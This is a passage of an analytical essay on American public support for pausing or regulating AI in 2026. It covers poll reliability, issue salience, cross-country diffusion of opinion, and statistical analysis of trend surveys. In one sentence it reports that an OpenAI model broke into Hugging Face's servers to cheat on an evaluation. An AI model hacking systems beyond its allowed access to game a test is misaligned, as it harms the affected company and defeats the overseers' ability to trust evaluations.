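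Other polling also suggests that the China argument has limited influence. In AP-NORC's poll of September 2026, slightly under half of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government's AI policy to focus on competing with China, as Ortutay and Sanders report, while about 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did. Quinnipiac's September poll did mention a drawback, and 86% of adults still supported independent safety standards "even if they slowed development", in the words of EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). That is strong evidence that Americans will accept somewhat slower development for the sake of safety. It is weaker evidence about a pause, because a pause would slow development far more and because falling behind China is a more frightening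 prospect than slower progress.

The Fox voters agreed much less about who should oversee AI. Of those polled, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A federal pause would have to come from Congress or the president, and only 35% of voters chose either one.

### Answers without much thought behind them

In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse noticed that many Americans gave different answers when interviewers asked them the same policy question again, with no sign that anything had persuaded them. He called these answers non-attitudes. People had no opinion on the subject but gave one out of politeness.

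Many people may answer survey questions about AI policy without having considered them before. The Future of Life Institute's survey, reported in detail in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that 44% of adults had used AI tools minimally or not at all. Only about half had thought about AI's long-term effects on society with any frequency, although a majority said they were concerned about them. Just under half could correctly say whether AI was already able to deceive humans. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) also reports a mismatch between what people know about AI and what they think they know. People who overestimate their knowledge will be more willing to answer questions they haven't considered.

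Another problem is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a pollster proposes. An example comes from the 15% of people in Bryson Gillette's poll who got no more than 7 of 16 answers right when tested on what AI can already do. An immediate pause was their second most popular approach to developing AI. But they were also among the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 39%, and technology companies were their first choice to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. These three answers are hard to reconcile. Acquiescence also affects the best-informed. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, though heavy regulation was their most popular approach.

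Ignorance about AI did not make people more afraid of it. Among those who scored highest on the test, 79% considered the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. The high scorers nevertheless ranked the pause lower. Their favourite approach was to regulate AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release, and the pause did not make their top three. If other people came to think as they do, the public could become more frightened of AI while moving away from a pause and towards regulation. (This is only a comparison between groups, and the high scorers also had more education and higher incomes.)

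Some of the answers look like mistakes. Across the whole sample, 23% called human extinction a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI. A few people may believe that, but the scale ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", and many of them probably chose "very bad" because extinction would be very bad. If so, confusion made the public look less cautious than it was, so careless answers don't always inflate support for restrictions.

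Sponsors can affect results by what they tell people before asking the question. Bryson Gillette told respondents that many AI researchers thought expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warned of "extreme risks". It also told them that supporters expected enormous benefits, so the description wasn't entirely one-sided. But most Americans have never read anything like it, so the survey's results are closer to what people would think after a short briefing than to what they thought beforehand.

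Polls conflict on which generation is more worried about AI, so campaigners relying on different polls would approach different age groups first. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 73% of those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. The two asked different questions, so both could be right. The institute also used an opt-in panel, so its figures may be less reliable.

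### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

When pollsters ask about AI by itself, people say it is urgent. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% called it very urgent. AI appears much less important when people weigh it against other subjects.

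The poll that ranked AI lowest among voters' concerns was commissioned for an organisation that had good reason to want a high ranking. Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had spent money to defeat, launched the organisation in September 2026. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last among 13 issues that the 1,502 registered voters polled said they cared about. Half of the same voters said AI was moving too fast.

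In October, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote, allowing more than one answer. EconoTimes reports that 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. A third of the public is a large share for an issue that barely figured in American elections until recently. But most of the people who named AI must also have named the economy, and nothing in the figures suggests that they would put AI first if they preferred different candidates on the two issues.

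Other pollsters found the same subjects at the top. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the leading priorities. On election day, the AP asked voters for the most important issue facing the country. About 4 in 10 said the economy and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy, which leaves about 3 in 10 for all other subjects (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026).

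These rankings count against Holly Elmore's claim that Americans now place AI danger above abortion and guns. AI came last of 13 issues, and the list probably included at least one of those two. She may have relied on a poll that listed different issues, which can change the rankings, or one that asked about threats instead of voting priorities. But if AI had overtaken both issues by June, its last place in a friendly sponsor's September poll is surprising.

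AI may matter more to people when it involves a building near them. In Gallup's October survey, 30% of registered voters rated data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. Quinnipiac found that 72% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their own community. "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address," said Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac's business school. Training a frontier model has no comparable effect on anyone's neighbourhood, and someone who votes against a data centre hasn't necessarily thought about a pause.

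Low salience helps explain how American politicians could ignore a 69% majority for three years, since few of them could expect to lose a seat over the issue.

### What a shallow majority can do

The sceptical case explains a good deal, but the majorities are harder to dismiss than sceptics suggest. Sponsor bias can't explain them, because YouGov and Verasight don't campaign for a pause and both found slightly more support than the Future of Life Institute did. Support also crosses party lines. In the Data for Progress poll, 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders–Casar bill. Two progressives proposed the bill, though some Republican respondents may not have known that.

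The same agreement appears in surveys about ordinary regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in its February and March survey that 65% of adults, including a majority in each party and among independents, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Rutgers found in August that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, even though the party with more confidence in AI had changed since 2024. When the AI Policy Institute described federal oversight in eight different ways, support ranged from 59% to 78%. That 19-point difference is a large wording effect, but a majority supported every version.

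Most of this evidence is about regulation, however, so it is weaker evidence of support for a pause. A majority supported a pause whenever these pollsters asked about it alone or against doing nothing. The one time the alternative was mandatory standards, far more people chose the standards.

Verasight found 36% of adults strongly in favour of a pause and only 5% strongly opposed. Ticking "strongly" in a survey takes little effort, so the 36% would not necessarily base their vote on the issue. But even if supporters are lukewarm, opponents are fewer and mostly lukewarm too.

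Broad but shallow support gives politicians some freedom to act, because a legislature can pass a policy that voters don't care much about. Hardly anyone chooses a candidate because of rules on aircraft maintenance, but governments make those rules because experts ask for them and few people object. A member of Congress who came to support a pause for other reasons, such as a private briefing or a frightening incident, could vote for it without expecting much anger at home. On this account, political support could grow quickly in 2026 without a change in public opinion, because the public was already willing to accept a pause.

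The same indifference protects politicians who do nothing. In AP-NORC's September poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and he continued to refuse a slowdown. The Democrats were poorly placed to exploit that disapproval, since only about half of their own supporters thought the party was better equipped to handle AI.

Supporters of this kind could also easily switch to a rival proposal. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that most supporters of the Sanders–Casar pause would accept mandatory safety standards if a senator offered them instead. They could do so without becoming any less worried about AI.

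## Two views on whether a shift in one country says anything about another

Almost all the evidence of quick change so far comes from the United States. Anyone who uses it to argue that opinion in Germany or Japan could also turn is relying on transfer, the claim that a shift of opinion in one country makes a similar shift in another more likely or more credible. An American shift could be evidence about other countries, because whatever caused it may also be present there, or it could itself cause opinion in those countries to change. It could also be neither evidence nor a cause.

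People mostly argue about transfer in passing, and several of the arguments on each side come from forum comments.

### The case that other countries are movable too

Most political issues, such as rents, differ from place to place. Frontier AI is unusually uniform, because a handful of companies build the strongest models and sell much the same product in most of the world. News of their accidents also travels quickly. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, told Euronews readers that an OpenAI model had broken into the company's servers to cheat on an evaluation. If that frightened people in the United States, there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't have frightened people in France.

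Elmore relies on something like this without defending it. All her examples of fast change are American, but her goal is an international treaty, so she needs opinion in other countries to be able to shift too. Her explanation, that people judge what is acceptable by looking at those around them, would at least apply in any country.

Forum commenters have taken the argument further. One predicted that as Chinese systems caught up with GPT-4, some of the people building them would inevitably realise they might be creating something that could surpass any human. Another pointed to the COVID lockdowns, which people quickly went from doubting to doing. Lockdowns are a good example for this side because governments as different as China's and Italy's imposed them within weeks of each other. A third commenter argued that American and Chinese leaders have the same selfish reason to prevent uncontrollable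 AI at home. If so, a government could change course before its public did.

The United States may also be a harder place than most to build support for a pause. It has most of the leading labs and a president who rejects any slowdown, so if support can grow there, it should be able to grow in countries with less to lose from a pause. One forum commenter guessed that support in the European Union might be as high as in the United States or higher, because the EU has no top AI labs. The commenter was less hopeful about China, where censorship makes advocacy difficult.

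### The case that a shift is a fact about one country

The rival view is that people respond less to AI itself than to how their political parties, newspapers, employers and governments treat it. Genetically modified crops are a precedent. Companies offered much the same seeds in the United States and Europe, but American farmers planted them widely, while public opposition kept most of them out of European fields.

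National differences could matter just as much for AI. People in a country that is short of nurses may welcome a machine that people fear in a country where many programmers have been laid off. If one party adopts the idea of a pause early, its opponents may reject it for that reason alone. Campaigners in a democracy can threaten to vote a legislator out, but in an authoritarian state they may not be allowed to organise, and decision-makers may not have to care what the public thinks.

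An argument that works in one country can also fail in another. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a forum post, describes effective altruism as "foreign and repulsive to the Chinese mindset" and predicts that altruistic appeals for AI safety will fail in China. This is one person's impression. Another commenter gave a more encouraging account, reporting that in private conversations Chinese people readily discussed safety concerns based on science and engineering, though emotional appeals from Western intellectuals had little effect. If both are right, people in China can be persuaded, but campaigners can't simply translate the American campaign.

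### Possible somewhere, possible there, likely there

The two sides often talk past each other because three claims sound alike:

1. Support for restricting AI can change fast in some country.
2. It can change fast in a given other country, such as Germany.
3. It is likely to change fast in Germany, and in the same direction.

One well-documented case is enough to show that fast change can happen somewhere, and no events in another country, such as Germany, could refute that. For political support, the American events of July to November 2026 come close to being such a case, because Altman and other company leaders changed position within weeks or months.

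To show that German opinion could change as quickly, we need a reason to think that whatever moved Americans, or something else, could move Germans. We also need to say how large the change would be and by when, because almost any opinion would change after a large enough disaster. A usable version of the claim might be that German support for a pause would rise by at least 15 points within a year of an accident somewhat worse than the one in July.

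It is much harder to show that Germany is likely to move towards restriction, because every one of several steps has to happen. The accident has to occur, and Germans have to hear about it and blame AI in general, not one careless American company. German parties then have to avoid a quarrel in which half the country takes the opposite side.

Even a fast shift in opinion can work against campaigners for a pause. Hajdari reports that in July Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, told American diplomats to counter talk of a US technology "kill switch" and the arguments for "AI sovereignty" that were gaining support in Europe. A European alarmed by American AI may want Europe to build its own quickly. That would be a rapid change of opinion, partly caused by the same systems that worry Americans, and it would make a pause harder.

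The evidence for local causes mostly counts against the claim that similar change is *likely* elsewhere. For example, people accepted genetically modified crops in one place and rejected them in another, but that doesn't show that Americans could never have turned against them.

### How much one shift should change our minds

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a shift in country A should raise our estimate that country B is movable. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. Let *M* mean that B is movable, in some defined sense like the 15-point one, and let *S* mean that we have seen a shift in A. Then

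$$\frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(\text{not } M \mid S)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(S \mid \text{not } M)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more likely the shift in A would be if B were movable than if B were not.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that B is movable, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the causes are shared, we might give A a 60% chance of shifting if B is movable and a 20% chance if it isn't. The ratio of those two chances is 3, so A's shift raises the odds to 0.75 and the chance that B is movable to 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. If the causes are local, the two chances might be 50% and 40%. The ratio is then 1.25, so the odds rise to 0.3125 and the chance that B is movable rises to only about 24%.

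We often won't know which kind of cause was at work. If we think each kind is equally likely, whether or not B is movable, we should average the chances across causes before taking the ratio. The averages are 55% and 30%, which gives a ratio of about 1.8 and a 31% chance that B is movable.

Even if opinion can move, it may not. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a big enough shock arrives within a year, and a 70% chance that opinion then moves towards restriction. Multiplying by both probabilities gives the last column of this table.

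| What we assume about the shift in A (invented numbers) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that B is movable | Chance that B moves towards restriction within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift seen yet | – | 20% | 7% |
| Local causes | 1.25 | 24% | 8% |
| Either kind, equally likely | 1.8 | 31% | 11% |
| Shared causes | 3 | 43% | 15% |

Someone who is right that the causes are shared can therefore double their estimate of the probability that B is movable and still expect B not to move this year. Different inputs would give different results, but the value in the last column can never be higher than the value in the column before it.

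A bigger shift in A isn't necessarily more informative. If Americans turned against AI because of their electricity bills, even a 40-point swing could have a ratio close to 1 for a country with no data centres. We also shouldn't multiply by 3 again for every country that shifts. Doing so for two countries would bring the estimate to 69%, but if the same accident moved both, the second shift is weaker evidence than the first. The second shift would, however, be a reason to think that the causes were shared, and surveys covering many countries are the obvious way to check whether they were.

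### Four channels

A shift could reach another country through shared events, contact between experts, bargaining between governments, or imitation of foreign policy.

A shared event, such as a widely reported accident, affects both countries directly, so support in B would have shifted even if support in A had not. We would expect the two shifts to happen at about the same time, and campaigners in B would gain little from a victory in A.

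Contact between experts can change political support without the public noticing. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause mentions "pretty successful low-level discussions with Chinese scientists". One forum commenter describes Concordia AI, which is based in China and Singapore, as one of the main links between safety advocates in China and the United States. Scientists can reach officials whom foreign campaigners can't, but these scientists are few, and officials can ignore their advice.

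The two countries can bargain without agreeing about the danger. A government that isn't afraid of AI might still accept limits if its rival does too, or in return for something else it wants. A commenter on another forum uses game theory to sort the parties into three groups. Some see a stag hunt, in which everyone prefers to stop as long as the others do. Others see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather keep going while the others stop, so a pause depends on detecting cheating. The rest see a deadlock, in which they want to race whatever anyone else does and would need other incentives to stop.

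A shift of opinion in country A may change how A's government sees the game, but country B's government may still see a deadlock. The shift could even weaken A's bargaining position, since B has no reason to make concessions in return for a pause that A's voters will insist on anyway.

This channel was active in September 2026. Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Altman suggested the two could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, but both had rejected a slowdown before they met, as *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports. China has accepted weaker commitments before. Hajdari notes that it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, along with 27 other countries and the EU.

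### What research on policy diffusion adds

For decades, political scientists have studied how countries influence each other's laws, under the name policy diffusion. *Transnational diffusion*, a review of the field, quotes a definition from Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, in which diffusion occurs when a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries".

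Researchers can't assume diffusion just because a policy spreads quickly. Aydin (2015), reviewing two books on the subject, explains that they test it against two alternatives: that each country acted for internal reasons, or that an outside shock hit all of them. These are the local and shared causes of the AI dispute. Aydin also lists four mechanisms of diffusion:

- **Coercion:** a powerful country or organisation applies pressure. The United States and the EU spread rules against money laundering partly by threatening sanctions and promising rewards.
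- **Competition:** a country copies a policy to keep up with rivals, for example by signing treaties that attract foreign investment.
- **Learning:** a government sees that a policy has worked elsewhere.
- **Emulation:** a government adopts a policy to look respectable, whether or not it expects benefits.

Competition would probably work against a pause, because a country that wants AI companies to invest has a reason not to pause when others do. Foreign governments would also be slow to learn whether a pause had worked, because one that prevented a disaster would look much like one that wasn't needed.

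The research that bears most directly on public opinion is by Katerina Linos, a law professor at Berkeley. The usual account is that policies spread between countries because experts and officials share ideas. In *Diffusion through Democracy*, Linos (2011) objects that politicians have to answer to voters at home. She argues that foreign examples can change what voters want, which gives politicians an electoral reason to copy those examples. A politician can point to other countries to show that a proposal is mainstream and not a wild experiment.

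Linos tested this on representative samples of Americans for her book, *The Democratic Foundations of Policy Diffusion* (2013). According to Goodman, a law professor at New York University, one group simply said whether it supported a policy, either universal health care or paid maternity leave. Other groups first heard that Canada had adopted it, that most Western countries had, that the United Nations recommended it, or that American experts did. People were much more favourable when they heard about the Western countries or the United Nations, even when the policy explicitly required higher taxes. Republicans responded more than Democrats, and in important cases poorly informed people responded more than well-informed ones.

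That is encouraging for campaigners, since most people know little about AI policy. But Linos and Goodman disagree about why it happens. Linos thinks foreign examples help voters judge whether a policy is good, while Goodman suggests that many people may just be conforming to what others do. If Linos is right, one respected country that paused AI could persuade voters elsewhere. The first country might have little effect if Goodman is right, because conformists wait until many others have acted.

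In either case, Linos's respondents heard about policies that other countries had actually adopted. *Cross-National Social Influence* likewise summarises earlier studies as finding that support for a policy rises once other countries adopt it. It adds that people's interests, measured by internet searches, spread across borders less often. The United States has not yet adopted a pause. Foreign voters have seen only polls, speeches and a bill, and we can't assume these would have the same effect.

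If Congress did pass a pause, people abroad would hear about it. Voters mostly get news about large and nearby countries, and Linos found that governments disproportionately copy the countries their citizens read about. Zaring (2013), in *Linos Book Symposium*, puts more weight on similarity, noting that countries tend to adopt the policies of similar countries, which are often their neighbours. An American pause might therefore have more influence in Canada than in India.

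A winning party can also spread a policy to other countries. *Why Dominant Governing Parties Are Cross Nationally Influential* gives the example of Margaret Thatcher, whose 1983 manifesto promised to privatise telecommunications. Her victory made the idea more attractive to parties in Ireland, France and Norway, and those countries later committed to privatisation. The 2026 American midterms are a poor comparison because the winning party had not promised a pause.

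The findings on health and family policy may not carry over to AI, partly because a pause doesn't yet have a standard form. Bradford, discussing Linos's evidence from 18 rich countries over 25 years, attributes the spread of maternity leave to strong, coherent international models. Family benefits had no such model and spread much less. Proposals to restrict AI look more like family benefits, since they range from a six-month halt to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

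Brewster (2013), in *Linos Book Symposium*, points out that voters struggle to judge monetary policy and so ought to rely heavily on rich neighbours and international institutions for guidance. Yet Europeans have fought bitterly over the low-inflation policies that Germany and the International Monetary Fund recommend. AI policy is also technical, and voters in a country asked to bear the costs of a pause could easily react the same way.

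Imitation through voters should also be weaker where voters have less power. Aydin reports that in Spain and Greece, foreign models influenced family policy more under democracy than under autocracy. Support for a pause is therefore unlikely to spread to China through voters, even if it can spread that way in Europe.

Aydin warns that researchers have mostly studied policies that spread and neglected those that didn't, so the published cases probably make diffusion look more common than it is. Even when a policy spreads, governments can adopt it without fully carrying it out. The other book Aydin reviews, by Fabrizio de Francesco, is about the spread of a procedure for assessing the effects of new regulations. Late adopters often took it up for symbolic reasons, and only a third of adopting governments went on to set up ways to evaluate whether it worked. Similarly, a country could announce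 an AI pause to look responsible but barely inspect its labs.

### When a shift abroad pushes the other way

News from abroad can also produce a backlash. *What Do Voters Learn from Foreign News* argues that people may follow a foreign government's example or reject it, depending on whether they see the country as a peer. In survey experiments in Japan and Taiwan, the researchers showed randomly chosen people a news report about South Korea's trade agreement with China. The news reduced opposition to a similar agreement among at least some of them. An American pause might likewise increase support for a pause among people who see the United States as a country like theirs and reduce it among people who see it as an adversary.

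Governments have another reason to do the opposite of what a rival does, because if one country slows down, the other may see a chance to get ahead. *Pause For Thought*, an earlier post on Astral Codex Ten, makes the familiar American argument that China would catch up during a pause. By the same reasoning, China would have a motive to keep going if America paused. Support in A for a pause could therefore make B's leaders keener on AI, even if B's public was as worried as A's.

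The rival may also doubt that the slowdown is sincere. Amodei's September essay called for slower progress, but it also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, concluded that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). They had an obvious interest in saying so, but a plan that limits the rival's chips is weak evidence that its author fears AI. Anthropic's decision to postpone its own next training run is better evidence, because Anthropic put itself at a disadvantage and asked nothing of China in return.

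## How far American opinion has moved since 2023

We need to know how large an American shift was before we can use it as evidence about Germany or Japan. We can't measure it by comparing polls about a pause, because each pollster described a different pause. Pollsters have repeated several other questions about AI in the same words, but most of these are about worry, harm or regulation. They measure general attitudes to AI, which may change without support for a pause changing.

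### The jump in early 2023

Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 38% were more concerned than excited. By the start of August 2023, 52% were. The share was 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Pew also found 37% in November 2021, but it first explained to respondents what AI programs do, so the identically worded series starts in December 2022.

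Concern rose by 14 points in less than eight months, far more than sampling error could produce. Most of the increase seems to have come from people who had felt equally concerned and excited, whose share fell from 46% to 36%. The share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%.

After that, opinion barely changed for three years. The June 2026 survey had a margin of error of 1.8 points, and the difference between two surveys of that precision has a margin of about 2.5 points, so none of the later movements is distinguishable from no change. Pew titled its chart of the series *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), which is accurate for the period as a whole, but all of the growth had happened by August 2023.

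YouGov found 69% in favour of a six-month pause on 3 April 2023, while concern about AI was rising sharply. This is the earliest pause poll on record, so although support appears to have been broad from the start, it may have become so only a few months earlier.

Concern may also have grown stronger since 2023 without changing people's answers to Pew's question. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified in 2026 gives the same answer both times.

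### A recovery, then a decline

Answers to other repeated questions changed more after 2023, and not always in the same direction. Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans every year whether AI does more harm than good. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% thought so in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The eight-point rise in the last year therefore only returned the figure to about its 2023 level. The most common answer in 2026, at 52%, was that AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

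Pew's series has no comparable dip in 2025. Both results could be right because the two questions measure different things. A person can think AI does as much good as harm and still feel more worried than excited.

A third series has enough readings to show roughly when opinion turned. Jason Jeffrey Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, wrote software that recruits 11 new American adults every day through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a scale that Jones converts to run from −3 to +3. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports the answers of 8,551 people between 18 April 2024 and 31 May 2026. The average fell from 0.99 over the first 30 days to 0.46 over the last 30.

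Jones also fitted two connected straight lines to the series. They fit best when they met at 18 April 2025, give or take about five weeks. Support rose by about 0.41 points a year before that date and fell by about 0.98 points a year after it. At that rate, the average would reach zero around the end of 2026, and Jones predicts +0.01 for December.

His averages are probably less precise than he reports. He gives a 95% interval of 0.40 to 0.51 for the last 30 days, when about 330 people answered. For an interval that narrow, their answers would need a standard deviation of about half a point, which is hard to believe on a scale running from strong disagreement to strong agreement. If the standard deviation were 1.7, the margin of error would be about 0.2 for each 30-day average and about 0.26 for the difference between two. The fall of 0.53 would still be well outside that margin.

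Prolific's users also aren't typical Americans. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares a Prolific sample with a more representative one that took the same survey in late 2024. The Prolific users saw less risk in AI, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. They were also more likely to have had a conversation with an AI or robot (64%, compared with 29% of the other sample). Jones's averages are therefore probably too favourable to AI. The trend is more reliable, provided Prolific's users didn't become more or less unusual over the two years.

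Jones's survey doesn't establish his conclusion that AI's rapid development has "not yet" made Americans want a pause, because it had no question about pausing. Someone can support further development and still want it to wait until it is safe.

He had run an earlier weekly survey whose final average, in April 2022, was 4.48 on a scale from 1 to 7. That equals 0.48 on the newer scale, almost exactly the level of May 2026. The match could easily be a coincidence, so it doesn't establish that support rose and then fell back to its level before ChatGPT. The earlier survey asked people how much they opposed or supported AI development, while the newer one asks whether they agree with a supportive statement, and some people agree with almost any statement.

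### What Quinnipiac's questions add

Quinnipiac University asked adults the same set of questions in April 2025 and March 2026. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the second poll's margin of error as 3.3 points, and the 11-point rise is much larger than chance would be likely to produce.

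Some of the new pessimists had probably been undecided before. The table gives the answers to five of the questions, with the April 2025 figure first in each cell.

| Question | Unfavourable answer | Favourable answer | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm or good in your daily life? | 44% → 55% | 38% → 34% | 18% → 11% |
| Will AI do more harm or good in education? | 54% → 64% | 32% → 27% | 15% → 9% |
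| Do the people leading AI development represent your interests? | 37% → 47% | 5% → 5% | 58% → 49% |
| Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? | 69% → 74% | 15% → 13% | 16% → 13% |
| Are businesses open enough about their use of AI? | 73% → 76% | 13% → 12% | 14% → 11% |

On daily life, the favourable answer lost only four points while the undecided share lost seven. Among people with an opinion, the pessimists' share rose from 54% to 62%, so about eight points of the change remain after setting the undecided aside. On whether AI's leaders represent people's interests, nearly all the movement was out of the undecided group. (For that question, the table counts people who said they didn't know enough as having no opinion.)

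Opinion changed most on jobs. In April 2025, 56% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and by March 2026, 70% did. Other pollsters found smaller increases on similar questions. Gallup's figure rose from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026, and Pew's rose from 64% to 71% between August 2024 and June 2026. People were less worried about their own work. In Quinnipiac's polls, 24% of employed adults were at least somewhat concerned in May 2023 that AI would make their job obsolete, compared with 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. This is another series with a low point in 2025.

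Quinnipiac published its first poll on 16 April 2025, two days before Jones's estimated turning point. If his date is right, Quinnipiac's baseline was taken when Americans were most favourable to AI, and a comparison starting a year earlier might have shown a smaller change.

The decline doesn't appear in every series. YouGov (2026) asked about AI's effects on jobs and on the economy in September 2025 and February 2026, and found no significant change in either. In February, 63% expected fewer jobs and 45% expected a mostly negative effect on the economy. If opinion had moved at the steady rate implied by Quinnipiac's jobs figures, the share expecting fewer jobs should have risen by about six points in those five months. Two ordinary polls might only just detect a change of that size, so YouGov's result doesn't contradict Quinnipiac's, but it makes a large, continuous shift less likely.

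### Anger, age and party

Overall confidence in AI can stay flat while Democrats and Republicans move in opposite directions. Rutgers asked Americans in late 2024 and again in July 2026 whether they were confident that AI would act in the public interest. Overall confidence barely changed, at 46%, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Jones found a similar crossover in support for AI development. Republican support moved above Democratic support in December 2024, just after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

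Both parties still favoured strict regulation, so a change in how much people trust AI doesn't necessarily change what they want done about it.

Rutgers also found that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. This is one of the few signs that feelings have become stronger as well as more widespread. Much of the rise would not show up in answers to Pew's question, because an angry person and a mildly uneasy one can both answer "more concerned than excited". Rutgers used non-random online samples of about 5,000 people, so the sizes of the changes it found are less certain than the sample sizes suggest, though the rise in anger is large.

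Young adults have changed more than others. Gallup found that the share of people under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. They were less negative than the public as a whole in 2023 and are now more negative. Jones also found that support fell more steeply among younger people. The 20-point rise in Gallup's results is larger than any national change these surveys found after 2023, but it took two years, and results for a single age group are based on fewer interviews.

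### The same people, four months apart

The results so far compare overall answers between survey rounds and don't track changes in individuals' answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center published both kinds of comparison. It interviewed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 people took part both times. The share who opposed building new data centres in their area rose from 48.9% to 60.6%.

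To test whether chance could explain this, suppose that opinion had not changed at all and ask how far apart two samples would typically be. The answer depends on the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary if the pollsters drew their samples over and over. Annenberg's design effect of about 1.67 has to go into the calculation, because weighting makes 1,320 interviews only as informative as about 790 from a simple random sample. Applying it to both rounds gives

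$$\sqrt{1.67\left(\frac{0.489 \times 0.511}{1330} + \frac{0.606 \times 0.394}{1320}\right)} \approx 0.025$$

or about 2.5 percentage points. The rise, which Annenberg puts at 11.8 points before rounding, is nearly five times that. Analysts usually call a difference significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone would produce one time in 20. Chance would produce a difference this large about twice in a million. Without the design effect, the standard error would be only 1.9 points, and the evidence would look even stronger than it is.

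By contrast, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65.4% to 67.9%, or about one standard error. On the same test, a difference at least that large would occur by chance roughly three times in ten if opinion had not changed. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 41.9% to 39.5%, also about one standard error.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) describes these broader views as having "held steady", which is a little too strong. Samples of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a true change of about seven points, so the survey could easily have missed a rise of three or four points in demand for regulation. But the rise in opposition to data centres was about nine points larger than the rise in demand for regulation. If we treat the two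 as independent, that gap is 2.7 standard errors, so it is fairly safe to say that opinion on data centres moved more.

### Why it helps to follow individuals

The test above treats the two rounds as separate samples, but 94% of the people in the summer round had also answered in the spring. Some of the sampling error is therefore the same in both rounds and cancels out in the comparison.

Annenberg's second method takes advantage of this. Give each of the 1,241 people a score of 1 if they opposed a data centre and 0 if they didn't, then subtract their spring score from their summer score. The weighted average change was 12.5 points. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors of the two rounds and $r$ is the correlation between people's answers, the standard error of the change is

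$$\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2r s_1 s_2}$$

If $r$ were zero, the standard error for 1,241 people would be about 2.6 points. Annenberg reports a correlation of 0.55 across the full range of answers to this question, which lowers the standard error to about 1.7 points and the 95% margin to 3.4. The published interval implies a margin of about 3.5.

This check is more precise, and it rules out the possibility that opposition rose because different people answered. The spring interview could still have made people pay more attention to data centres, but if interviews had that effect, we might expect answers about regulation to have changed too.

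The figures imply that roughly 19% of the panel moved into opposition and 7% moved out of it, if the design effect is similar for changes. About a quarter of the panel therefore changed their answer in four months. Some of them were probably giving the kind of unsettled answers that Converse noticed in the 1960s. But purely random answers would have a correlation near zero, so most people had at least some view that lasted from spring to summer. Answers about AI's effect on the country were slightly more stable, with a correlation of 0.64.

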